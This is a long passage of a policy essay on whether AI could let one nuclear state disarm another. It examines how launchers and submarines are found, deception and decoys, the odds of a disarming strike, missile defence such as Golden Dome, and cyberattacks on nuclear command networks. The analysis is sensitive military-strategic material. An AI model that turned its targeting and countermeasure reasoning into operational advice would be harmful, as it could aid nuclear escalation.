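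Loss and Johnson accept that an imperfect system could still be dangerous. A leader who thought an attack was coming might consider such a system good enough, especially if missile defences seemed able to stop the surviving missiles. Kallenborn goes further and argues that AI needs only to show the attacker where the launchers are for a short time. He doesn't expect AI to endanger the launchers from day to day, but in a crisis this possibility could make both sides nervous, since neither would know whether the other had found its missiles.

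### Could AI help the hider more?

A government that wants to hide its launchers can use AI too. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may help it more than it helps the government looking for them. In *Military Deception* (2019), he and Marjory Blumenthal describe "fog of war machines", automated systems that plan deception. One technique trains one program to produce fake images or signals and another to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. This method can create photographs of people who don't exist, and it could also create convincing sensor readings of imaginary launchers.

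The hider could also try to confuse the enemy. Geist and Blumenthal suggest arranging decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment so that neither software nor analysts can make sense of the scene. Mixing fakes into everyday radio traffic would also deprive the enemy of clean training examples. Loss describes simpler tricks, such as changing a launcher's outline so that it no longer matches the training images, or building shells that make ordinary vehicles look like launchers. A hider might even manage to plant false examples in the enemy's training data.

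Geist's most convincing argument is that the hider knows which objects are launchers and which are decoys, while the attacker has to guess. The hider can photograph both with its own satellites, run image-recognition software on the pictures and keep adjusting the launchers and decoys until the software fails. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a favourable review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2025) adds that it would be absurd to expect a nuclear-armed state to watch its forces become vulnerable and do nothing.

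Geist also argues from computer science that more sensors won't give commanders a complete picture of a battlefield. The data may be false, and deciding which data to ignore requires a theory that the data can't supply. As data is added, the computation needed to combine it can also grow faster than computers can keep up. Lin points out that the result about computation applies to the worst case, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. An attacker also needs only the positions of one or two hundred large vehicles that have to use roads, rather than a picture of the whole battlefield. Finding them is hard, but it is a much more limited problem. The computational argument therefore seems weaker than the one about deception.

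The war in Ukraine, however, offers some evidence that deception has become harder, which New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) attributes to the spread of weapons guided by military and commercial sensors. But armies at the front are under constant observation from short range, and a missile unit thousands of kilometres inside Russia or China would not be.

### Can better sensors defeat the countermeasures?

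Some countermeasures can be defeated fairly easily if the attacker uses several kinds of sensor. A net that hides a parked launcher from a camera may not hide the tracks leading to it, and a plywood decoy doesn't give off an engine's heat. Lieber and Press argue this more generally, noting that North Korea might jam radar satellites and still have to worry about cameras, drones and sensors hidden beside the road. A countermeasure can also create a new weakness. A launcher that keeps radio silence is harder to find but may not receive its launch order, and extra guards at a hiding place may reveal it.

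A defender, however, only has to break the chain from detection to strike at one point. Overhead sensors can't see a launcher in a tunnel, and an attacker that knows where the tunnel is still has to work out which exit the launcher will use, or seal them all. Decoys only have to be good enough that the attacker can't tell them from launchers in time. If 400 such decoys accompany 100 launchers, the attacker has to attack 500 targets, and each extra decoy probably costs less than the warhead aimed at it.

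A more drastic option is to attack the satellites, which Russia and China are both getting better at. A large constellation is harder to destroy than a few big satellites, but a defender could jam its radars over a particular area for the few minutes that matter. However, jamming shows the attacker where to look, and an attack on satellites in a crisis could look like the start of a war.

For now, Russia and China seem to have the advantage over an attacker searching for their mobile missiles, while North Korea is in a much worse position. The balance would shift if an attacker could watch the interior of a large country continuously and in sharp detail, and had weapons close enough to strike within minutes. AI would help with both, but the satellites, drones and missiles would account for most of the expense and difficulty.

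China's arsenal was vulnerable for years without anyone trying to disarm it. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test whether China could have retaliated after a Soviet first strike in 1984 or an American one in 2000 or 2010, before China built its desert silos. He found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured, and concluded that the country sets a very low standard for effective deterrence.

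If China was relying on the attacker's doubt, AI could be dangerous even without finding every launcher. A map showing 132 Chinese launchers, each with a seemingly reliable probability beside it, might persuade a leader who would have distrusted blurred photographs. Lieber and Press warn that concealment can fail almost overnight without the owner noticing, so China might not discover that its hiding places were known. Better deception would reduce that risk, but Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that governments are likely to feel less secure when they can't tell what their rivals are hiding.

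## Can AI find missile submarines?

A missile submarine is harder to find than a mobile launcher because seawater blocks most of the sensors that work on land. It absorbs radar waves almost at once and light within a couple of hundred metres. Sound travels much farther, but it bends as the water's temperature and pressure change, and a searcher has to pick out the submarine's sound from the noise of waves, animals and ships. Missile submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

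On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described how AI might help find missile submarines. Software could combine faint clues from thousands of sonars, magnetic detectors and radar satellites with intercepted messages, and underwater drones could patrol alongside these sensors. Winter-Levy doubts that this would work, because the physics is so unfavourable and the submarines' owners would respond with jamming and decoys.

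### Sonar

Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't give the hunter away, but it reveals only the direction of a sound, so the hunter usually has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance directly. But a submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so it has a chance to escape.

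*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a 2021 Chinese naval study that estimated the range at which American passive sonar could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, which leads from the East China Sea to the Pacific.

| | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large sonar array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

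Missile submarines patrol slowly, so the left-hand figures matter more. The strait is about 250 kilometres wide. In the best conditions, one seabed array could detect a slow submarine across about half of it, and in the worst, across only 10 kilometres. The ranges vary so much because sea conditions change. In the deep South China Sea, for example, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

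AI can help sort submarine sounds from other noise, but as with mobile launchers, a program that misses fewer targets also raises more false alarms. False alarms accumulate quickly at sea because a program searching a large area decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint sound is a submarine. Tracking software then joins some of them into the paths of submarines that don't exist. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power.

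In published work, the most successful programs combine machine learning with models of how sound moves through the ocean, but they still do worse as the signal gets fainter. They also need recordings to learn from. A navy with fixed sensors in its own waters can record background noise all year and knows where its own vessels are, so it can train a better program than a navy hunting far from home.

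Active sonar doesn't depend on how much noise the target makes, so it has become more important as submarines have become quieter. Its range can still be short. One study of the Yellow Sea, which is at most 140 metres deep, found that a 10-kilohertz sonar could typically detect a submarine 3.5 to 5 kilometres away. A navy can improve detection by placing transmitters and silent receivers in different spots, and AI could help combine the echoes. Stefanick expects such networks to be among the most cost-effective ways to find submarines over the next 20 years. They suit a navy guarding its own coast, since an enemy could hear the transmitters and attack them.

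### Magnetic sensors, radar and lasers

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect this from about one kilometre away. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could extend the range to six kilometres. Because the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, the sensor would have to be about 216 times as sensitive. It would also pick up more natural disturbances, and decoys could fool it more easily. AI could filter out some of these false signals, but an aircraft with a six-kilometre detection range flying at 400 km/h would still need nearly three months to sweep 10 million square kilometres once.

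Radar can't penetrate the water, but it might detect a submarine's wake where the wake reaches the surface. American and Soviet scientists worked on this from the 1970s. A Chinese simulation from 2017 found that radar could identify a wake, but was much less likely to if the submarine was slow or deep or the wind was strong. A missile submarine on patrol is normally slow and deep. AI might recognise a wake that a human analyst would miss among ordinary waves, provided some trace of it reaches the surface.

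Lidar, which sends out laser pulses and measures the reflected light, can detect objects a short way below the water's surface. China's Guanlan ocean science project plans to use it from satellites, and the project's scientists caused some alarm by describing it as a step towards a "transparent ocean". Depth severely limits lidar, however. If water halves the light every 20 metres, a reasonable figure for clear ocean, a pulse that travels 100 metres down and back keeps about a thousandth of its light. At a depth of 200 metres, only about a millionth returns, even before allowing for how little the submarine reflects.

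Clouds also block lidar, and they cover 50 to 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to hit a submarine a few times while passing overhead. Any other object ten metres across could set off a false alarm.

### Underwater drones

A drone could in principle follow a submarine closely enough to avoid the limits of long-range sensors. But a missile submarine can stay submerged for months, and few drones could keep up for long. A Chinese study calculated that a large drone with an improved power system could travel for about 12 days at 9.3 km/h, covering 2,780 kilometres, but for only a little over a day at 19 km/h, covering 560 kilometres.

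Drones could take turns following a submarine, but no one would know in advance where it was going, so replacements would have to wait all over the ocean. Stefanick assumes that a drone can call its replacement from ten kilometres away. Covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus others in transit or under repair. He considers even ten kilometres generous, because a signal loud enough to travel that far could alert the submarine. At five kilometres, the number would rise to 400,000.

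Better AI would let drones avoid fishing nets, cope with currents and make decisions without contacting their operators. It would help less with their limited energy supply. A diesel engine gives a drone more range but makes it easy to hear. A small nuclear reactor would need so much soundproofing that the drone might cost almost as much as a crewed submarine.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

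The United States has tracked an enemy's missile submarines before. Soviet submarines of the 1960s and 1970s were noisy, and their missiles' short range meant they had to cross the Atlantic or Pacific to threaten American cities. Those heading into the Atlantic passed through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where American seabed microphones could pick them up. Attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, could then follow them. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

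Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that this intelligence was much better, and second-strike forces therefore far more vulnerable, than most experts believed. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but expects critics to point to how often they rely on words such as "likely" and "could have". Long and Green's evidence that the United States could find Soviet submarines is much stronger than their evidence that it could have sunk them all before any fired. Still, anyone relying on public information at the time would have thought the Soviet submarines were safer than they were, and the same could be true of a submarine force today.

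The American advantage shrank for several reasons. In 1972 the Soviet Union sent the first Delta I submarine to sea, with missiles that could fly 4,210 nautical miles (about 7,800 kilometres), according to the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III*. Such submarines could threaten the United States from waters near the Soviet Union. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who spied for Moscow, revealed details of American submarine operations and the seabed microphones. From the late 1970s, the Soviet Union also built much quieter submarines.

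*The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg 2005) describes how American strategy in the 1980s still explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war. But Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage in quietness that made trailing possible. It also has fewer attack submarines, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

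American submarines may not have been perfectly safe either. In 1972 the CIA judged that Soviet commanders probably thought it "risky and unworkable" to trail Western missile submarines. Yet *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020), an article on the hobbyist website Hackaday about a declassified CIA report, says that a Soviet boat once followed an American missile submarine for six days without using sonar. Following one submarine would not have threatened the rest of the fleet.

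### Could American submarines become vulnerable?

Lieber and Press, who argue that nuclear arsenals in general are becoming easier to destroy, see the Soviet experience as a warning. Snyder and Pelopidas object that better sensors and computers won't necessarily help again, because physics limits what they can do. They say the debate should start from the greatest distance at which a hunter could detect an American missile submarine, which Lieber and Press never estimated. The Navy keeps the boats' noise levels secret, but Snyder and Pelopidas think a 1980s estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class is reasonable.

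That range leaves a lot of room for disagreement. If sound spread evenly in all directions, a hunter could hear a 110-decibel submarine from ten times as far away as a 90-decibel one and search for it ten times as fast.

In March 2018, Lieber and Press had answered a similar objection from the physicist Alvin Saperstein, who wrote that no improvement allowed by the known laws of physics would prevent submarines from retaliating. They replied that the United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and that the next American submarines would have to evade sensors developed over the following 30 to 40 years. Their reply is a good reason not to assume that submarines will always be safe, but it doesn't show how anyone would find an American one.

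Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, considers American missile submarines at sea "essentially invulnerable" and expects them to stay that way for 20 years or more. He also expects Russian and Chinese submarines to remain reliable for retaliation, though they need more protection. His main reason is that new technology will help protect submarines sooner and more cheaply than it will help find them. An ocean-wide tracking system would also be so large that the targeted country would know about it in advance and could prepare decoys and jamming.

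The main weakness of this forecast may be that it examines only 20 years in detail, while the Naval Submarine League expects the new Columbia-class submarines to serve until 2080, long after that period ends. Stefanick acknowledges that the United States must keep testing new ideas in case some combination of sensors works better than expected.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost has been the main obstacle to finding missile submarines. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford a dense network of radar and lidar satellites to spot submarines, and fleets of drones to follow them, while its rival would struggle to pay for countermeasures. He says lidar can detect submarines as deep as 200 metres.

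Cheaper hardware would help a country search for submarines. A fleet of 100,000 suitable drones would cost $500 billion at $5 million each, but $50 billion at a tenth of that price, which the United States could afford. But cheaper satellites still couldn't see through cloud, and a submarine deeper than 200 metres would be safe even by Pimpale's figure. Even a country far behind in AI could afford some countermeasures. It could create a false target by playing a recording of a submarine through a loudspeaker, and its captains could slow down to make their wakes harder to detect. Pimpale's argument would be much stronger if AI also discovered a new way to detect submarines at long range.

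If anyone does make such a discovery, it will probably be the United States, according to Defense One (2020), because the US Navy has long worked on finding its own submarines. For example, a Johns Hopkins University laboratory spent more than 20 years studying threats to American missile submarines and developing countermeasures (Holmboe and Seymour, *APL's Submarine Security Program*). Making the discovery first could give the United States time to protect its own fleet, but Russia and China might not learn that theirs had become vulnerable.

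### Russian and Chinese submarines

| | Patrol area | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Atlantic and Pacific, tens of millions of sq km | Very quiet boats and a vast ocean | Departure from port, or an unexpected advance in detection |
| Russia | Barents and Kara Seas, Sea of Okhotsk, about 3 million sq km | Nearby ships, aircraft, mines and seabed sensors | American attack submarines near its bases |
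| China | South China, East China and Yellow Seas, about 3 million sq km | Much the same as Russia | Probably noisier boats, and exits to the Pacific that the United States and Japan watch |

Even the smaller Russian and Chinese areas are hard to search. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines. Each hunter moves at 10 km/h and detects anything within ten kilometres. The Americans know which area of 600,000 square kilometres each target is in, send two hunters to each, and meet no resistance. The two can sweep 400 square kilometres an hour, so covering the area once takes about 63 days. Because the target may move into water they have already searched, the chance of finding it after t days is

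1 − e^(−t/63)

After 60 days, the hunters have a little over a 60 percent chance of finding any particular submarine but only about a 10 percent chance of finding all five. After 180 days, the chances are about 95 and 77 percent. If AI doubled the detection range, the hunters would need half as long. Without better sensors, the United States would need about 1,800 attack submarines to do in one day what ten can do in 180. Ten hunters would need about five years to reach the same chances in an area ten times as large, which is roughly the problem facing anyone looking for American submarines.

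The defender can also search for the attack submarines that are hunting its missile submarines. If its sensors are three times as likely to detect an attack submarine on any given day as that submarine is to find its target, the defender will make the first detection 75 percent of the time. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead the follower past friendly seabed microphones. Russia has been installing such sensors in the Arctic, and its designers advertise a drone that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 kilometres. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi, then about $300 million, on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

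An attacker could skip the search by waiting outside a port and following each submarine as it left. This is the most realistic threat to the Russian and Chinese fleets, but the pursuer must be quieter than its target to stay hidden. In 2021 an American general described Russia's newest attack submarines as "very quiet, nearly on par" with American ones, and Stefanick infers that Russia's newest missile submarines may be almost as quiet.

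The evidence on China is mixed. In 2009 American naval intelligence rated China's missile submarines as easier to detect than Russia's Akula-class attack submarines, but Chinese sources say newer versions are quieter. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Navy couldn't be confident of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun. He wanted American submarines to follow every one from the start of its patrol. But in a war over Taiwan, the United States would need many of the same American submarines to attack Chinese ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

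Such a war could threaten China's missile submarines even if the United States had no plan to destroy them. These submarines share waters with Chinese attack submarines, which American forces would be trying to sink, and a crew using passive sonar might not be able to tell the two types apart. China has only six missile submarines, so it could see the loss of one or two as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

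## Could one state disarm another completely?

To disarm Russia or China, an attacker would have to destroy silos, mobile launchers and submarines in one coordinated strike. Even if it were very likely to destroy each weapon, it would probably miss a few, because small chances of failure add up over hundreds of targets.

### The odds of a perfect strike

Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines and can sink any that it finds. If the chances are independent, it has only a 60 percent chance of sinking all ten (0.95^10). If it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, it has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. The table also includes 320 silos with two warheads aimed at each.

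| Target | Chance of destroying each | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 100 mobile launchers | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 320 silos | 99% | 3.2 | 4% |
| All 430 | | 4.7 | under 1% |

For a 90 percent chance of destroying all 430, the attacker would need a failure rate of about one in 4,000.

Some surviving targets would matter far more than others. A launcher carries one missile, but a Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, according to *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* by the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026). If an attack destroyed 429 of 430 targets and missed only that submarine, Russia could still destroy dozens of American cities.

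In a real attack, many failures would have a common cause. If the attacker tracks every submarine with the same software and the defender has learned to fool it, all ten may escape. In every row below, each submarine has a 95 percent chance of being found.

| Source of the errors | All ten found | All ten escape |
|---|---|---|
| Each submarine separately | 60% | almost never |
| Half separate, half shared | 75% | 2.5% |
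| Entirely shared | 95% | 5% |

Shared errors make a perfect strike more likely, but they also make a failed strike much worse. Three or more submarines escape only about 1 percent of the time if errors are independent, but if errors are entirely shared, one attack in 20 misses all ten submarines and leaves the enemy with perhaps 1,000 warheads.

Shared errors also limit how confident a leader can reasonably be. A leader who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy has secretly defeated the whole tracking method can't put the chance of success above 90 percent, however precise the tracking looks. More sightings by the same method won't remove that doubt, because they could all be wrong for the same reason.

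Engineers normally find such faults by testing the whole system, but a state can't rehearse a disarming strike, in which it would have to destroy every enemy weapon within minutes while the enemy tried to stop it. It can practise only parts of the strike, such as following submarines, as the United States did in the Cold War, or attacking mock launchers. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy pointed out that an attacker can't try out malware on a rival's real command network either, because the test might look like the start of an attack. The attacker would have to build a model of the network, and the model's accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about a closely guarded system.

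### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that cost has been the main obstacle to destroying submarines and that AI could cut it tenfold by the mid-2030s, and he extends this argument to the other five tasks.

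Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a country that relies on interceptors will run out of money first. He supposes that a country with a large lead in AI could build interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival still paid $1 million per missile. Adding a missile would then cost the rival ten times as much as stopping it would cost the defender.

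He expects the savings to come from office work. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration for another 21 to 22 percent. Parts can be expensive for the same reason. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the difference pays for design and testing.

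These figures support a smaller saving than Pimpale needs. If AI did all the research and administration at both companies for free, their costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold reduction, they would also have to cut the cost of making and launching their products by two-thirds or more. Some of that cost is engineers' time, which AI could reduce, but the rest is materials, welding and assembly. Free research would save a smaller share of the cost for a company that builds 100,000 interceptors, because the design cost is already spread over so many units. Pimpale's example also assumes that the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only bring an interceptor down to the price of the missile.

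In a longer version of the argument, Pimpale says the most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime. Mobile launchers would be in their garrisons, bombers on their airfields and most submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. If there were two, a 95 percent chance of finding each would give about a 90 percent chance of finding both. The attacker's submarines could hit the fixed targets from near the enemy's coast in under ten minutes, while he thinks the enemy's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response.

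This is a much easier problem than hunting 100 launchers on the move, but a government would have little reason to attack in peacetime. In Ellsberg's formula, striking first makes sense only if the enemy seems likely enough to strike, and that chance is close to zero until a crisis begins. By then, the enemy would probably have sent its launchers and submarines out. A peacetime strike would appeal mainly to a government that wanted to dominate its rival or expected to be weaker later.

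### Would the other side have time to adapt?

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* emphasizes speed more than cost. It argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because each new weapon arrived slowly enough for the other side to respond. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern ICBM in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before Soviet forces became harder to destroy. AI that improved itself and then took over military research might similarly put one country years or decades ahead of its rivals.

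Even this essay gives low odds to defeating deterrence by destroying weapons alone, though it rates a combination of attack and missile defence as more plausible. It concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry. Russia has almost none, so it would be in more danger, though the essay predicts that the leading countries will outgrow and outlast it rather than attack it. On this view, a nuclear arsenal gives a country more time, but that is of little use if the country can't develop AI in the meantime.

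Evidence from 2026 supports the premise that AI can do original research. AI models have made discoveries in mathematics and physics and found previously unnoticed weaknesses in cryptography. Pimpale's timetable may be too slow. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s, but leading models already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

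However, discoveries in mathematics are a poor guide to how fast anyone can build weapons. A computer can check a proof, but engineers have to build an interceptor and fly it, often several times. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If a weapon takes six years to design and four to build and test, it would still take four years even if an AI designed it instantly.

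Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to develop the ability to disarm a rival. The rival could do much to protect its arsenal in that time. China's recent build-up took only a few years, even without the urgency that an American plan to disarm it would create. Pimpale replies that the leader could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. This is plausible for software, but less so for anything that requires building factories or digging tunnels.

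Winter-Levy distinguishes advances that rivals can see from those they can't. Other governments would notice thousands of new satellites or an ocean full of sensors, but they might not notice if the United States became much better at analysing the images and signals it already collects. Such an advance, if sudden, could leave a rival exposed without its knowing, much as the Soviet Union was slow to learn how well the Americans could follow its submarines. But better analysis can reveal only what the sensors have recorded, and it doesn't reduce the time a missile takes to reach its target.

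### Shooting down what survives

Pimpale thinks missile defence is what makes a disarming strike viable, because an attacker that can intercept a few missiles doesn't need to destroy every one on the ground. By his figures, the United States has only 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from ICBMs, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance of stopping it to 96 percent, if the interceptors fail independently, but uses up all 44 on 11 warheads.

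Most existing defences against long-range missiles try to hit warheads as they coast through space. A light balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path there as a real one, because there is no air to slow it down. If the surviving Russian submarine released four convincing decoys with each of its 100 warheads, the United States would face 500 objects. It would need 2,000 interceptors to fire four at each, and about four real warheads would still get through on average. Even without decoys, an attacker can saturate a defence by firing more warheads than its interceptors can stop.

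AI could help tell decoys from warheads by combining readings from several sensors. But it would need training data on the enemy's decoys, which the enemy has good reason to hide. Winter-Levy suggests that a country might even stage missile tests so that the other side would train its software on misleading data.

Interceptors do much better in some circumstances. Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* reports that Israeli interceptors stopped about 85 percent of the ballistic missiles and drones that Iran launched in June 2025. That rate is impressive against conventional weapons, but it would let through 15 of 100 nuclear warheads. Lamb and Grego write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about 70 years without showing that it can intercept a single long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

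One way to avoid decoys is to hit the missile during its first few minutes of flight, while its engines are burning and before it releases its warheads and decoys. The interceptors have to be close, so the United States would keep them in low orbit. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth continually, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the missile to reach it in time. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society estimate that stopping one modern solid-fuel ICBM could take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit.

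Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors. If stopping each missile takes 1,600 of them, they could stop roughly 60 missiles launched together from one area. That would be far too few to stop a full Russian attack, but it might be enough to stop the 16 missiles of a single surviving submarine.

### Golden Dome in 2026

The American missile defence programme Golden Dome includes interceptors in orbit, so it is a test of how quickly such a system could be built. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system that does roughly what Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. He insists that outside estimates misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it.

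Interceptors in orbit are the most expensive part of Golden Dome. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the Congressional Budget Office assumed 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. It also assumed that each would last only five years, because thin air at that height drags satellites down. The United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year, and over 20 years the replacements would cost about three times as much as the original set.

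If Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors cost the same and lasted as long, replacements alone would cost about $440 billion a year. A tenfold fall in price would reduce that to $44 billion, which the United States could afford. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) offers some support for Pimpale's focus on the hardware, since a cheaper design could reduce the price of an interceptor. But factories would still have to build about 55 satellites a day, and rockets would have to carry them into orbit in full view of Russia and China.

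The present programme is far from that scale. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage is due by 2028 and will mostly connect existing defences. It is meant to stop an attack by a country such as North Korea, or a surprise strike on American leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, depends on technology still in development. Twelve contractors passed ground tests of parts for the orbiting interceptors in 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027. The Cipher Brief reports that Guetlein has told Congress the Pentagon won't produce space-based interceptors if they prove unaffordable.

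Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Congress has provided nearly $25 billion, but that senators object to how the Pentagon wants to fund the rest and have asked for an independent cost estimate. Waterman's *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (2026) cites a former Pentagon official who doubts that the programme will outlast Trump's presidency.

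The budget office found that even the $1.2 trillion system "would be overwhelmed" by a full Russian or Chinese attack, though it could handle a small one, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports. Russian and Chinese planners may worry more about the system's ability to stop a small attack, because that may be all they could launch after a first strike on their arsenals.

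Nuclear states can also avoid a missile shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean and attack a coast, and a desperate government could smuggle a bomb into the enemy's country in advance. Neither method is as quick or as easy to control as a missile. But an attacker would also have to be confident of stopping these weapons, and interceptors in orbit would be useless against them.

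### Cutting off the order to fire

Disabling a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could prevent retaliation without destroying the weapons. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, says the American network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, and fixed and mobile command centres. Much of it is duplicated so that a single failure doesn't disable the whole network. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Even a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon might not destroy them, so locating them more precisely might not help an attacker.

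AI might help an attacker more by finding flaws in software. Someone who broke into the network could try to blind warning sensors, delay messages or make commanders distrust what they saw. Winter-Levy thinks this is the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3 and the hardest to assess, because outsiders don't know what flaws exist and defenders will use AI to find and repair them. Pimpale, too, thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system outright and more likely to cause confusion and delay.

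A delay would matter most for silo missiles, which must launch within minutes to escape an attack. If the enemy's leaders have only three minutes to decide, a three-minute delay leaves them no time. Submarines can launch later, and an attacker who stopped a government from sending orders for six hours would still have to find its submarines in that time. In the earlier example, ten American attack submarines needed months to find five.

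Some governments have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he or she concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate, and an attacker can't know what it says. The Soviet system Perimeter was also meant to make retaliation possible if the leadership was killed. With such arrangements, destroying the capital and every transmitter might not prevent retaliation.

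A cyberattack is also hard to keep ready. The attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for months or years, and a routine update could close the attacker's way in even if the defender never knew about it. If the defender discovered the intruder, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Russia's stated policy allows it to use nuclear weapons in response if an attack disables the infrastructure its retaliation depends on.

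Recent news about cryptography has made this subject seem more urgent. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the American government and are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to such encryption faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

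No published report has linked these weaknesses to nuclear systems. They matter here mainly as an example of how AI can find a flaw that a system's owners don't know about, and how the finder can keep it secret for a time. To stop a launch order, an attacker who had broken the code would still need to intercept or alter the order on every channel that could carry it.

### Would a leader trust the answer?

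Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. They think physics will keep the oceans difficult to search, and that a country with silos, mobile launchers and submarines won't lose them all to the same advance. A new way of detecting submarines, for instance, wouldn't reveal a launcher in a tunnel. They also stress that some countermeasures are cheap. A government can put netting over roads or have its launchers drive faster without matching its rival's AI.

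They acknowledge that time is the weak point in their case. They expect danger if AI improves faster than governments can protect their weapons, especially in a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. They think governments should prepare for this even if it is unlikely. But armed forces would still have to test the new technology, train people to use it and rewrite their plans, and people can't do these things as fast as a computer works.

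A president would also have to believe the result. Lalwani imagines advisers announcing that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the system had detected every Chinese deception, and then order hundreds of nuclear explosions on that basis. Lalwani doubts that a president would do this. Her argument is persuasive for a cautious leader, but leaders have acted on confident intelligence that turned out to be wrong, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over its supposed weapons of mass destruction.

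Winter-Levy points to the years when the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not. American leaders didn't attack, partly because they didn't want to fight another war or be seen as the aggressor. The comparison is imperfect, since the American arsenal was small for most of that time and could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's army. But it is the only case of a great power whose rival could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

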